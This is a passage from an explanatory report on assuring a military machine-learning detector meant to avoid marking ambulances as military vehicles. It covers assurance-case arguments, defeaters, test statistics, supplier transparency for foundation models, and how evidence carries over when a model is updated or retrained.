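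They also want assessors to consider how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. That ratio determined how much the detector's process record was worth. It would also help with the two incompetent engineers, because a log written by one person and verified by another is about as likely to exist whether or not they are competent.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that avoiding numbers also has risks. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that relying on numbers can be dangerous too. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

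One use they suggest is estimating the effect of being wrong. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in an argument that the detector's error rate is 1 in 10,000, but thinks the rate could be 1 in 50 if the argument is mistaken. The expected rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 900, which is slightly over the limit. More than nine-tenths of that rate comes from the 5% chance that the argument is mistaken. A risk owner who saw only the 95% figure might approve the detector, but the expected rate is a reason to find out what could make the argument wrong.

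This reply deals with most of the counterexamples, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not report tests of whether assessors who use their method reach accurate figures, or even similar ones. Graydon and Holloway had suggested checking for similarity by giving the same argument to several people. An armed force could do that cheaply with the detector's process record. It would ask ten assessors, working separately and without seeing the test result, how confident they are that the detector has the better error rate. If their answers ranged from 40% to 95%, their confidence after the 600 clean encounters would still range from 53% to 97%, and the risk owner would know not to rely on any one assessor's figure.

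## How is the combined case argued, and what if process and tests disagree?

If ten assessors' confidence in the detector ranges from 40% to 95%, averaging their figures would hide what they disagree about. One may doubt the labels, while another may expect the detector to be flown in snow. Writing the argument out lets the assessors find the statement they disagree about and check it, even if nobody can credibly quantify the result.

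### A written argument for the detector

The test report directly supports only one statement, that the testers ran the detector on 600 encounters with ambulances, none of them in snow, and that the scoring software recorded no errors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call this a claim about "something measured". The risk owner needs a claim about "something useful". At 95% confidence, the most that 600 clean encounters can support is:

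> When there is no snow, the detector marks no more than 1 ambulance in 200 as a military vehicle.

The step from the first claim to the second is sound only under certain conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby state as side-claims. Most of the detector's process evidence supports these side-claims.

| Side-claim | Process evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers did not train or tune the model on the test footage | access logs, dataset hashes and a log of every test run | clips of one ambulance in both the training and test footage |
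| The labels are right | a log of where each vehicle was during the exercise | labellers who took some ambulances for army lorries |
| The encounters are independent and typical of service without snow | the collection log | 600 passes over the same six ambulances |
| The detector on the drone is the one the testers ran | configuration records for the model, threshold and hardware | a different threshold on the drone's computer |

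If one of these side-claims is false, the measured claim is still true, but the risk owner can no longer infer the useful claim from it.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. One of them, Abraham Wald, advised armouring the engines, even though returning aircraft had only 1.11 bullet holes per square foot there, compared with 1.73 in the fuselage. The figures came only from aircraft that had survived, and most of those hit in the engines had not returned. The detector's testers would introduce the same bias if they scored only the video that arrived intact, because a weak radio link blurs the encounters in which the detector is most likely to be wrong.

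Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if its supporting claims and side-claims are true. They assume that a step is fallacious or missing a claim if its supporting claims merely suggest the conclusion. The detector's requirement is 1 in 1,000, and its ODD may include snow. The test supports a claim that is five times too loose and does not cover snow, so the argument needs more than the test to show that the detector meets the requirement.

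### Adelard's templates

Evidence from development could supply some of what is missing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, under contract to Dstl. One template covers a sensor that uses a machine-learning model to classify objects seen by a camera. The claim that the model meets its requirements has two branches. One contains the results of real and simulated trials, and the other covers development, including whether the algorithm is suitable, the data are adequate, and competent staff followed a defined training process.

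A side-claim about "combined confidence" has to justify joining the two branches. Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging". They suggest that the development branch might supply a prior belief for the trials to update, and point to conservative Bayesian inference as a method. If assessors cannot agree on a credible prior for the detector, this side-claim has no support, and the detector's development record cannot tighten the claim from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, however good the record is. The risk owner can ask for more trial encounters, or accept the looser rate for a use where the operator catches most of the errors.

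The templates also use process evidence at a lower level, to support other evidence. A report supports a claim only if the report is trustworthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues would show this through good process, competent people, configuration management and security. They warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". For example, a log supports the test, access controls support the log, and an audit supports the access controls. They suggest moving arguments for trust into a separate claim where many parts of a case rely on them.

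Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, assessors can stop investigating once they are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. For the detector, an auditor might stop at the access log if the customer administers it, but investigate further if the supplier does.

A good side-claim can make a test result much more valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented figures in which incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the testers have an unreliable standard for judging its answers. If the testers test only when an assessment gives high confidence that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13%. Correct software passes about 99% of the time either way. The assessment therefore makes a pass about seven times as likely from correct software as from incorrect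 software, up from three times, without any more testing.

The templates have limits for military use. Bloomfield and colleagues had a surveillance drone in mind as one application, but they assumed it carried only passive defences and left out the ethical and legal questions of autonomous warfare. They had not yet filled in the templates for a particular vehicle when they published them.

### Using defeaters

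*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, reports that existing assurance cases were "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Part of its remedy is to search systematically for defeaters and record how the developers dealt with each one.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds:

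- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the detector marks several ambulances under camouflage nets as military vehicles.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as scoring software that silently skipped any clip it could not read.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. The 600 encounters may all be genuine and correctly scored, but if they all took place in daylight, they do not support a claim about night flights.

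Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for each template and possible responses to them. Developers can collect more evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim or change the argument. To address the missing snow, they could film ambulances in winter or take snow out of the ODD. They could also argue that the detector is safe in snow because separate software hides its marks in those conditions. That software would need its own tests.

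In Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported once somebody raises a defeater against it, until the defeater has been investigated. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the claim returns to its previous status. If it confirms the defeater, the claim usually remains unsupported but does not become false. For instance, finding a test clip in the training set does not show that the detector makes too many errors. The claim becomes false only if the confirmed defeater is its exact negation, such as a finding that the detector's error rate is above the limit.

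### The four combinations

In the table below, a record is strong if an independent checker has verified it and it supports all four side-claims. Tests are good if they contain enough clean, representative encounters to support the claimed rate.

| Record and tests | What the risk owner may conclude | What to investigate | Restrictions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record, good tests | The detector meets the tested rate in the tested conditions | Assumptions that the record and the tests share | An ODD no wider than the tested conditions; staged fielding |
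| Strong record, bad tests | The detector does not do what the record led people to expect | Whether the errors are real, then why the process missed the cause | A narrower ODD if operators can recognise the bad conditions; otherwise refusal until a new version passes |
| Weak record, good tests | The detector may be good, but the score may not show it | Which side-claims the gaps affect | No reliance on the marks until a new test, unless operators identify every vehicle by other means |
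| Weak record, bad tests | There is no good reason to rely on the detector | Whether the supplier is capable of fixing it | Refusal |

Even when the development record is strong and the tests are good, the true error rate may be higher than they suggest. Fielding in stages limits the resulting harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this could work for airliners. To enter service, a new type needs assurance only for its first few aircraft and first few months, not for the whole life of every aircraft, and safe operation then provides evidence for the next stage. If the detector's true error rate were 1 in 200, a fleet that meets 5,000 ambulances a year would wrongly mark about 25, while ten drones that meet 100 a year between them would wrongly mark about one every two years. But the drones' flights add evidence only if somebody later finds out what the vehicles really were.

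When the development record is strong but the test results are poor, the easiest response is often to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude the conditions in which the detector failed. An exclusion is useful only if somebody can recognise the excluded condition before relying on the output. An operator can see snow and switch the detector off, but one who could tell that there was an ambulance under a camouflage net would not need the detector. The risk owner should also ask what else the development process might have missed besides the nets.

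Good tests with a weak development record are the hardest case to judge, because some gaps in the record matter more than others. If the developers kept no notes on why they chose one model over another, the risk owner loses some direct support but can still count all 600 encounters as evidence. If nobody can show that the test footage was kept separate from the training data, the score itself is in doubt. An army can address that by filming new ambulances and keeping the footage to itself. New footage would help less if the concern were a backdoor.

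Until the new test is finished, a human check is an adequate restriction only if the operator has another source of information, such as a patrol on the ground. An operator looking at the same blurred video may make the same mistake as the detector.

If the detector has a weak development record and poor test results, an army might still run it on its drones to collect footage for a better one, without showing anyone what it marks.

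### Why a failure outweighs a good record

A good process record gives the risk owner a reason to expect the detector to recognise ambulances. If testers then find that it gets too many of them wrong inside its ODD, they have direct evidence of how the detector behaves, whereas the record only supported a prediction. The developers may have done everything the record describes, but the risk owner can no longer infer from their work that the detector recognises ambulances well enough.

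The number of errors needed to reject a claim depends on the claim. A detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600 encounters, so one error is compatible with the claim, though it should lower the risk owner's confidence. Such a detector would make three or more errors only about 2% of the time, so a risk owner who saw three should reject the claim. A claim without exceptions is easier to reject. If the developers say that their software always hides the marks in snow, one visible mark in a snowstorm disproves the claim.

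A clean test result cannot make up for a flawed development record in the same way. Suppose an auditor cannot tell whether the developers trained the detector on the test footage. If they did, it could have memorised the clips and would probably make no errors. If they did not, a detector with an error rate of 1 in 200 would have only a 5% chance of a clean result. Because training on the test footage would also produce a clean result, a supplier cannot use that result to show that the footage was kept out of training.

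Failures need checking too, because a wrong label or a fault in the test equipment can make a correct answer look like an error. But a checker can often settle this by replaying one clip, while accepting the clean score means trusting all 600. Some faults that would discredit a clean score, such as testing on training footage, also make a failure more worrying, because a detector that makes errors on footage it was trained on will probably make more on footage it has never seen.

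The remedies also differ. A new test can restore support for a claim that lost it because of a broken record, but after a confirmed failure the developers have to change the detector or the claim.

### An old system with lost records

This reasoning seems to give the wrong answer for an old system with a good record. Suppose a detector has flown for 15 years, its maker has closed, and nobody can find the training records. It has encountered 40,000 ambulances without a reported error. Ground patrols independently identified the vehicle in 4,000 of those encounters, and the detector had marked none of those vehicles as military. By the rule for error-free tests, those 4,000 encounters support an error-rate limit of about 1 in 1,300, which is better than the requirement. It would be strange to ground this detector for lack of paperwork and replace it with a new one that had perfect records but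 only 600 encounters.

The maker's record is still flawed, but the years of service have made much of it unnecessary. The encounters took place after the developers trained the model, so the footage cannot have leaked into the training set. The patrols' reports replace the labels. The air force's maintenance records can show that the model and its threshold stayed the same throughout. The argument still has the same side-claims, but the operator now provides the evidence for them.

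The rule therefore needs a qualification. A clean test result cannot make up for a defective development record if the result depends on that record, but enough independent evidence of behaviour can make up for a lost record.

The case for the old detector also has weaknesses. The patrols may have stayed near main roads, where ambulances are easy to recognise, and the 36,000 unchecked encounters are weak evidence because nobody would have noticed most errors. Long service can also make people complacent, as it did with the Nimrod. Without training records, nobody can judge how the detector would perform in new conditions. A risk owner could reasonably keep it in its present role, with the same camera and over the same kind of terrain, but refuse to extend its use.

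The reason the records are missing also matters. Files can easily disappear over 15 years when a company closes. A supplier that cannot produce an access log three months after the test either did not keep one or does not want to show it, and both are reasons to doubt its other records.

### How the weighing goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to treat two overlapping arguments as independent, which counts a shared assumption twice. Under the latest version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, from December 2025, if two arguments each give 49% confidence in a claim, their combined confidence could be anywhere from 49%, when both rule out the same problems, to 98%, when they rule out entirely different ones.

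*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, recommends combining alternative arguments so that a case relies on fewer assumptions. For the detector, assessors could list the assumptions behind the data audit and the test, then identify which ones they could drop because they have both pieces of evidence. If the audit and the test use the same definition of an ambulance, assessors must still assume that the definition is correct.

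An assessor can also count one document twice, for example by using the access log both to justify trusting the test score and to raise the prior confidence. Both uses may be legitimate, but both fail if the log turns out to be false.

The search for defeaters can become box-ticking too. Diemert and colleagues describe a measure that reports how many of the defeaters in a case the developers have resolved. A team could raise 40 trivial doubts about the detector, resolve them all, and report 40 of 41 defeaters resolved while the doubt about missing snow remained open. Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence in the claim or only restore it to its earlier level. The second view is safer here because a team then gains nothing by inventing doubts that are easy to answer.

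Confirmation bias affects how assessors read the evidence. An assessor who knows that the detector made no errors in 600 encounters may skim a collection log that they would have read line by line if the detector had just failed. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against this, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. An army could give that job to someone who had no part in the project and have them read the records before seeing the test score.

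Schedule pressure does the most harm near the end of a project, when there is no time left to film in winter and accepting a doubt is quicker than resolving it. Assurance 2.0 lets developers accept small doubts as residual, but Bloomfield and Rushby insist that somebody justify this. A doubt that is serious by itself can never be residual, and minor ones can add up. In their example, ten code-checker warnings that need human review might be acceptable, but a hundred would not. A team about to miss its deadline will be tempted to call a serious doubt minor. The risk owner can make this harder by agreeing the categories of doubt before testing starts and giving the decision to someone who is not responsible for the delivery date.

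Nobody seems to have measured how consistently assessors judge cases like this one. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from Diemert and colleagues' interviews with 19 practitioners, who most often relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and who named subjectivity as one barrier to assessing confidence. Diemert and colleagues did not test whether two practitioners would reach the same verdict on the same case. Until someone does, a risk owner could have two assessors work separately and list the defeaters they consider unresolved. If only one assessor lists the missing snow, the other would have to explain why it does not matter.

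## What if the process record does not cover the model in use?

Two assessors can compare their doubts only if they have a record of how the model was developed. That record may not cover the model in use, either because another company built the model and has disclosed little about it or because someone changed the model after the assessors had finished.

The detector's developers may have started from an image model that another company trained on pictures it will not describe. The army may later add a commercial language model to turn the detector's log into a daily summary of vehicle movements for headquarters. An officer who acts on the summary relies on that model as well as the detector, and the army may know almost nothing about how the language model was built.

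### What model makers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It uses 100 indicators of how much each developer makes public. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven of the best-known suppliers (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 36.

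Training data is one of the subjects the companies disclose least about. Twenty of the indicators concern data, including its main sources and mix of languages. Most companies publish many test results, but none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests. If one of these models has a high published score, a risk owner therefore can't use the public record to rule out that test material was in its training data.

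Some companies do not disclose even basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six of the 13 companies assessed, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero in this category.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the index team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the amount of computing used for training in its 2024 report but not in 2025.

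The index covers public disclosure, and a defence customer may learn more in private. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses give some reason for hope, since they scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), but average only 30 on the index. An army that downloads such a model can inspect it and keep it unchanged, but still won't know what went into it.

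Model cards are supposed to help, but Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, found that nobody forces developers to fill them in honestly, most cards do not separate claims from evidence, and suppliers tend to use them to promote the product. Longer system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, have too little structure, and readers can find the evidence in them convincing without noticing what is missing.

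### What the ministry asks of suppliers

The Ministry of Defence requires as much confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI it develops itself. Its teams must make suppliers show that they are competent to deliver the product. Suppliers that use third-party software must give compelling arguments that it does not undermine confidence in the result. The provenance of all training and test data, including third-party data, must also be assured and documented. Before anyone re-uses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information about it, such as its known errors and operational design domain (ODD), to understand the risk.

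Few commercial language models could meet the provenance rule with the information their makers now publish. A project could still use one as an exception, but it would have to state what it does not know about the model and explain why those gaps are tolerable.

The ministry recommends but does not require that contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout the system's life, and settle who owns them. A team that leaves out these terms could discover after signing that it has no right to the records it needs to meet a compulsory requirement. The ministry also recommends checking whether foreign export controls on data and models would stop British forces from modifying the system.

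### What each remedy can recover

Powell and Oswald, at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, designed a system card for national security buyers after interviewing 28 people in government, industry and universities. It has six parts: a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review. Ideally, the supplier and customer would fill it in together. The supply-chain part records which organisation handled each stage of development and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from.

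If the supplier refuses to answer, the customer fills in what it can of the template and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For the detector, one entry might read "pictures used to train the base model: not disclosed". The risk owner still doesn't have the data record but can now ask which claims depend on it. Powell and Oswald recommended trying the template on real systems and reported no results from its use.

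A contract can require the supplier to answer questions about the model in use. Suggested clauses would give the customer the right to audits and spot-checks, evidence of where datasets came from, and reports of faults. If a supplier will not hand over its code or data, a neutral party could hold them in escrow for an independent auditor to examine. Suppliers could also have to disclose accuracy test results and any other customers that might pose a security concern.

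The army's contract cannot give auditors an access log that nobody kept, and it does not bind a company that sold the base model to the detector's developers. A supplier might instead give a warranty that its data is sound. The army could then be entitled to compensation if the warranty proves false, but the warranty would not help anyone predict how the detector will behave.

To create a signed record of origin, a model's maker calculates a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose a swapped or corrupted copy, but it would not show whether the model was trained well.

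| Remedy | What it can recover | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System card | a list of what the supplier has and has not disclosed | whether the supplier's answers are true |
| Audit rights | a check of those answers against the original records | anything the supplier never recorded, and the work of companies outside the contract |
| Signed record of origin | proof that the army has the file the maker released | how the maker trained it |
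| Extra testing | evidence of behaviour that does not depend on the supplier's records | behaviour in untested conditions, very rare errors and hidden triggers |
| Limits on use | nothing about the model, but less harm if it is wrong | everything that was unknown before |

Extra testing is the best answer to undisclosed overlap between training and test data. The army could test the language model on logs from exercises held after the model's release. The maker cannot have trained the model on those logs, so the army would not need a statement about the training data to rule out overlap. The army would have to keep the logs from the supplier afterwards, or the next version might be trained on them.

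Limiting the model's job can make some of the missing records less important. If the summary only reports how many vehicles the detector marked in each area, ordinary software can compare every number with the log before an officer reads it. A model that also judges what the enemy intends would need much stronger evidence, because no log contains the right answer to check that judgment against.

### How nuclear operators assess commercial devices

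Nuclear power stations have a similar problem with instruments such as temperature sensors and radiation monitors. Many contain software that the maker did not develop to nuclear standards and regards as a trade secret. Guerra and Hinde explain in *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* that operators buy these devices in small numbers, which gives makers little incentive to help with an assessment. An army that buys a few licences for a popular language model may have no more influence.

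Operators are therefore interested in third-party certificates, but these are rarely accepted for commercial products at the highest levels of integrity. The accompanying reports typically leave out the details of development and testing. Guerra and Hinde's firm, Adelard, found significant weaknesses in the development of a system already certified to safety integrity level 3, the second highest of the four levels in IEC 61508.

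A certificate may also rest on assumptions that do not fit the buyer's use. For example, a device's calculated rate of safe failures depends on which failures count as safe. A blank screen might be a safe failure for a civilian buyer of the detector, but it would not be for a convoy commander who relies on the detector to find enemy vehicles.

Guerra and Hinde recommend assessing three things together: whether the device behaves as required, where it might be vulnerable, and whether its development met the relevant standards. Assessors use weaknesses in the development process to decide where to test. For an older device with missing records, they would look for evidence of good practice, identify the gaps, and then examine the behaviour those gaps could affect.

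The detector's buyers could do the same. If the maker of the base model cannot say whether its training pictures included night scenes, the testers can film more ambulances at night. This works less well than it does for a sensor, because engineers can often work out which functions a weakness in ordinary code might affect, whereas a gap in a model's training data can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it.

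Complexity is a further obstacle. Guerra and Hinde use a reliability model in which the average time between failures that an assessor can claim rises with the time a device has run and falls with the number of faults in it. A program with ten times as many faults must run ten times as long to support the same claim. Larger programs usually contain more faults, so a fixed amount of process and testing can justify a program only up to a certain size. The small program in a temperature sensor may be below that size. The reliability model counts faults in lines of code, so it does not apply directly to a language model, but it is hard to believe that something so much more complex would need less evidence.

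When the evidence is uncertain, an assessor can make a weaker claim. Guerra and Hinde mention an experiment in which experts judged whether systems had reached safety integrity level 2 and, because they had doubts, treated them as level 1. A risk owner could likewise approve an opaque model for a less critical role than its test scores seem to justify.

### Who would do the extra work?

The Ministry of Defence accepts that its teams may need additional assurance capabilities when a supplier's evidence falls short, but it may struggle to find them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies in late 2025. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses technology in general, but called its ability to assure AI "nascent" and "not mature". The ministry itself has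 reported a shortage of qualified staff, and defence also has limited secure computing and data infrastructure.

Several interviewees considered outside assurance firms critical for filling these gaps. But those firms often have limited access to training data and to details of how the armed forces will use a system, so hiring one does not by itself make up for a supplier that discloses little. No scheme exists to certify the firms either, so it is hard for the ministry to tell which ones do good work.

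Karner and colleagues add that senior decision-makers and procurement specialists may not know what evidence they can ask suppliers to produce. This could be the easiest problem to fix, because a standard set of contract clauses would help even a team with no machine-learning expert. One interviewee wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, companies to carry out the assurance, and the government to validate the result itself or through a third party. The army could then use its few experts to specify the detector's test and keep the footage, and leave most of the paperwork to others.

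### Changes after approval

Even a complete record goes out of date when the system changes. Armed forces buy platforms over decades, but the AI models on them have to change within days or hours, a mismatch that Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call the "lifecycle paradox" in *Software-Defined Defence*. They work at fortiss, a Munich research company that offers to help build such systems, so they have an interest in faster updates. They still list incremental certification, which would build on earlier approvals instead of starting again, as something to demonstrate between 2027 and 2029.

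For now, British projects have to follow the Ministry of Defence's general rules on modification. When developers update an AI system, for example with new training data, testers must check both its existing and its new behaviour. They can check existing behaviour with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the change broke anything. Retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one.

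Projects must also have procedures for keeping behaviour acceptable through every modification, and users must take part in testing after retraining. If engineers make a substantive change to the equipment that runs the model, such as installing a new processor or operating system, they must show that the model still performs satisfactorily. The ministry does not specify how much of the old evidence a project may keep.

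Configuration records show what changed and which version each test result belongs to. Regression tests show whether the behaviour changed in the conditions tested. The army needs both, because without the records it might run a perfect regression test on the wrong version, and the records alone would identify the model but not show whether it still recognised ambulances.

Guerra and Hinde describe change records for nuclear devices that include an analysis of each change's effects. Engineers use this analysis to decide what evidence still applies and which tests to repeat. If a change affects only the colour of a warning light, a reviewer may be able to confirm that the code for measuring temperature has not changed. But retraining the detector can alter every parameter in the model, so a reviewer cannot tell from the change record whether the effects are limited to snow.

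| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New processor, same model | data and training records; test footage and labels | test results on the new processor |
| New camera, same model | records of how the developers trained the model | test footage and results; the argument that the training data resembles what the camera sees |
| Retraining with more footage | old data records; test footage that developers have not seen | training log and all test results |
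| Unannounced update by the supplier | the army's own requirements and test material | everything about the model, from an unknown date |

A new processor is the easiest case, because the testers can run the same footage on the old and new processors and compare the outputs frame by frame. They will notice even small differences that do not cause an error.

A new camera is harder to test, because nobody can know what it would have seen on last year's flights. The testers need new footage, but they can save some work by flying the old and new cameras together. They can then match vehicles they have already identified in one camera's video to the same vehicles in the other's, and any difference in the detector's marks is probably due to the camera.

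### Updates nobody announced

A supplier that runs a language model on its own computers can replace the model and keep the same name. The army does not hold the model file, so it cannot calculate a hash to check whether the file has changed. Its configuration record might therefore show the same product for a year in which the supplier changed the model five times.

A contract could require the supplier to keep one version of the model available, give notice before changing it and allow time for new tests. Powell and Oswald want customers to revise the system card after every supplier update or retraining. They also suggest saving time-stamped versions, so that investigators can examine any version that caused harm. If the supplier will not agree to such terms, the army could run its own copy of a model with published weights. It would then control when the model changes, but would also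 have to maintain it.

The army can also look for unannounced changes by having the model summarise the same 300 logs every day. If an update alters 1 summary in 100, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will be different. A language model's wording often varies even without an update, so the testers should compare facts, such as the number of vehicles, and they need to know how much those normally vary. An unusual difference would show that something had changed, but the army would need a full test to find out whether the new version was acceptable.

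### Retraining the detector for snow

Suppose the developers film 286 more ambulance encounters in snow, which raises the number in the training set from 14 to the required 300. They retrain the detector and ask the risk owner to approve the new version.

The old model's 600 clean results do not count as results for the new one. The footage is still useful, and running the new model on it takes little work. If the new model also makes no errors, its 600 clean encounters support the same limit as the old model's, 1 in 200 without snow. The two tests do not add up to 1,200 encounters, because they used the same ambulances.

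The argument for reusing the footage depends on what the developers learned from the first test. In this case they learned only that the old model had made no errors, and they decided to retrain because the data table showed too little snow. If the access logs show they never saw the footage, the 600 encounters are nearly as good a test as before. If the old model had marked an ambulance under a camouflage net and the developers had then added pictures of nets, the testers would need new footage with nets in it. The testers should also record how many retrained versions they tried, since one of several could pass by luck.

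Rerunning the footage will probably reveal serious forgetting. If the new model wrongly marks 1 ambulance in 100, it has a 99.8% chance of making at least one error in 600 encounters. Smaller changes are easier to miss, since a model whose error rate had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would still have a 55% chance of making no errors. The testers can learn more from the same clips by comparing each version's confidence that an ambulance was a military vehicle. If that confidence rose across many clips, the new model might be closer to making errors even if it had made none.

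Problems may be most likely in fog, which makes a scene pale and blurred much as falling snow does. Only 47 of the 600 encounters took place in fog. If retraining caused the detector to mark 1 in 50 ambulances in fog, there would be a 39% chance that the error did not appear in any of those 47 encounters. The testers should therefore film more fog as well as snow.

### Can the old results count as well?

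An army might want to keep relying on evidence that it cannot rerun. Suppose the old model had the same service record as the 15-year-old detector, with 4,000 checked encounters and an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 on its error rate, but nobody kept the video. If the new model marks an ambulance, either the old model would have marked it too or the mark is new, so the new model's error rate cannot exceed the old model's error rate plus the rate of new marks on ambulances.

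If the new model adds no marks on the 600 stored encounters, the rate of new marks is below about 1 in 200. Adding this limit to the old model's gives about 1 in 170, which is worse than the 1 in 200 that the new test supports on its own. To reach 1 in 1,000 this way, the testers would need about 12,000 encounters without a new mark, four times as many as they would need to test the new model from scratch. The combined limit also deserves less confidence, because either estimate could be wrong. The comparison does need less labelling, because both models could run on the same drones and people would have to check only the vehicles that the new model marked and the old one did not.

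A different design would let the army keep much more of the old evidence. The developers could leave the old model unchanged, train a second model for snow, and add software that chooses between them. If that software sends all 600 stored encounters to the old model, with the same threshold and hardware, all 600 results still count. If it mistakes fog for snow in 12 of them, the testers have to redo those 12. The service record also becomes useful again, as long as the software rarely switches models by mistake. The drawback is that the new software could fail, for example when thin snow leaves enough bare ground to look like summer.

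Neither design provides evidence about errors in snow. If a fifth of the ambulances that the detector will encounter are in snow, the testers could match that proportion by filming 150 snowy encounters and adding them to the 600. With no errors in all 750, the test would support an average limit of 1 error in 250 encounters. The 150 snowy encounters alone would support a limit of only 1 in 50. If the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies in every condition, the testers need about 3,000 error-free encounters in snow, however good the retraining record is.
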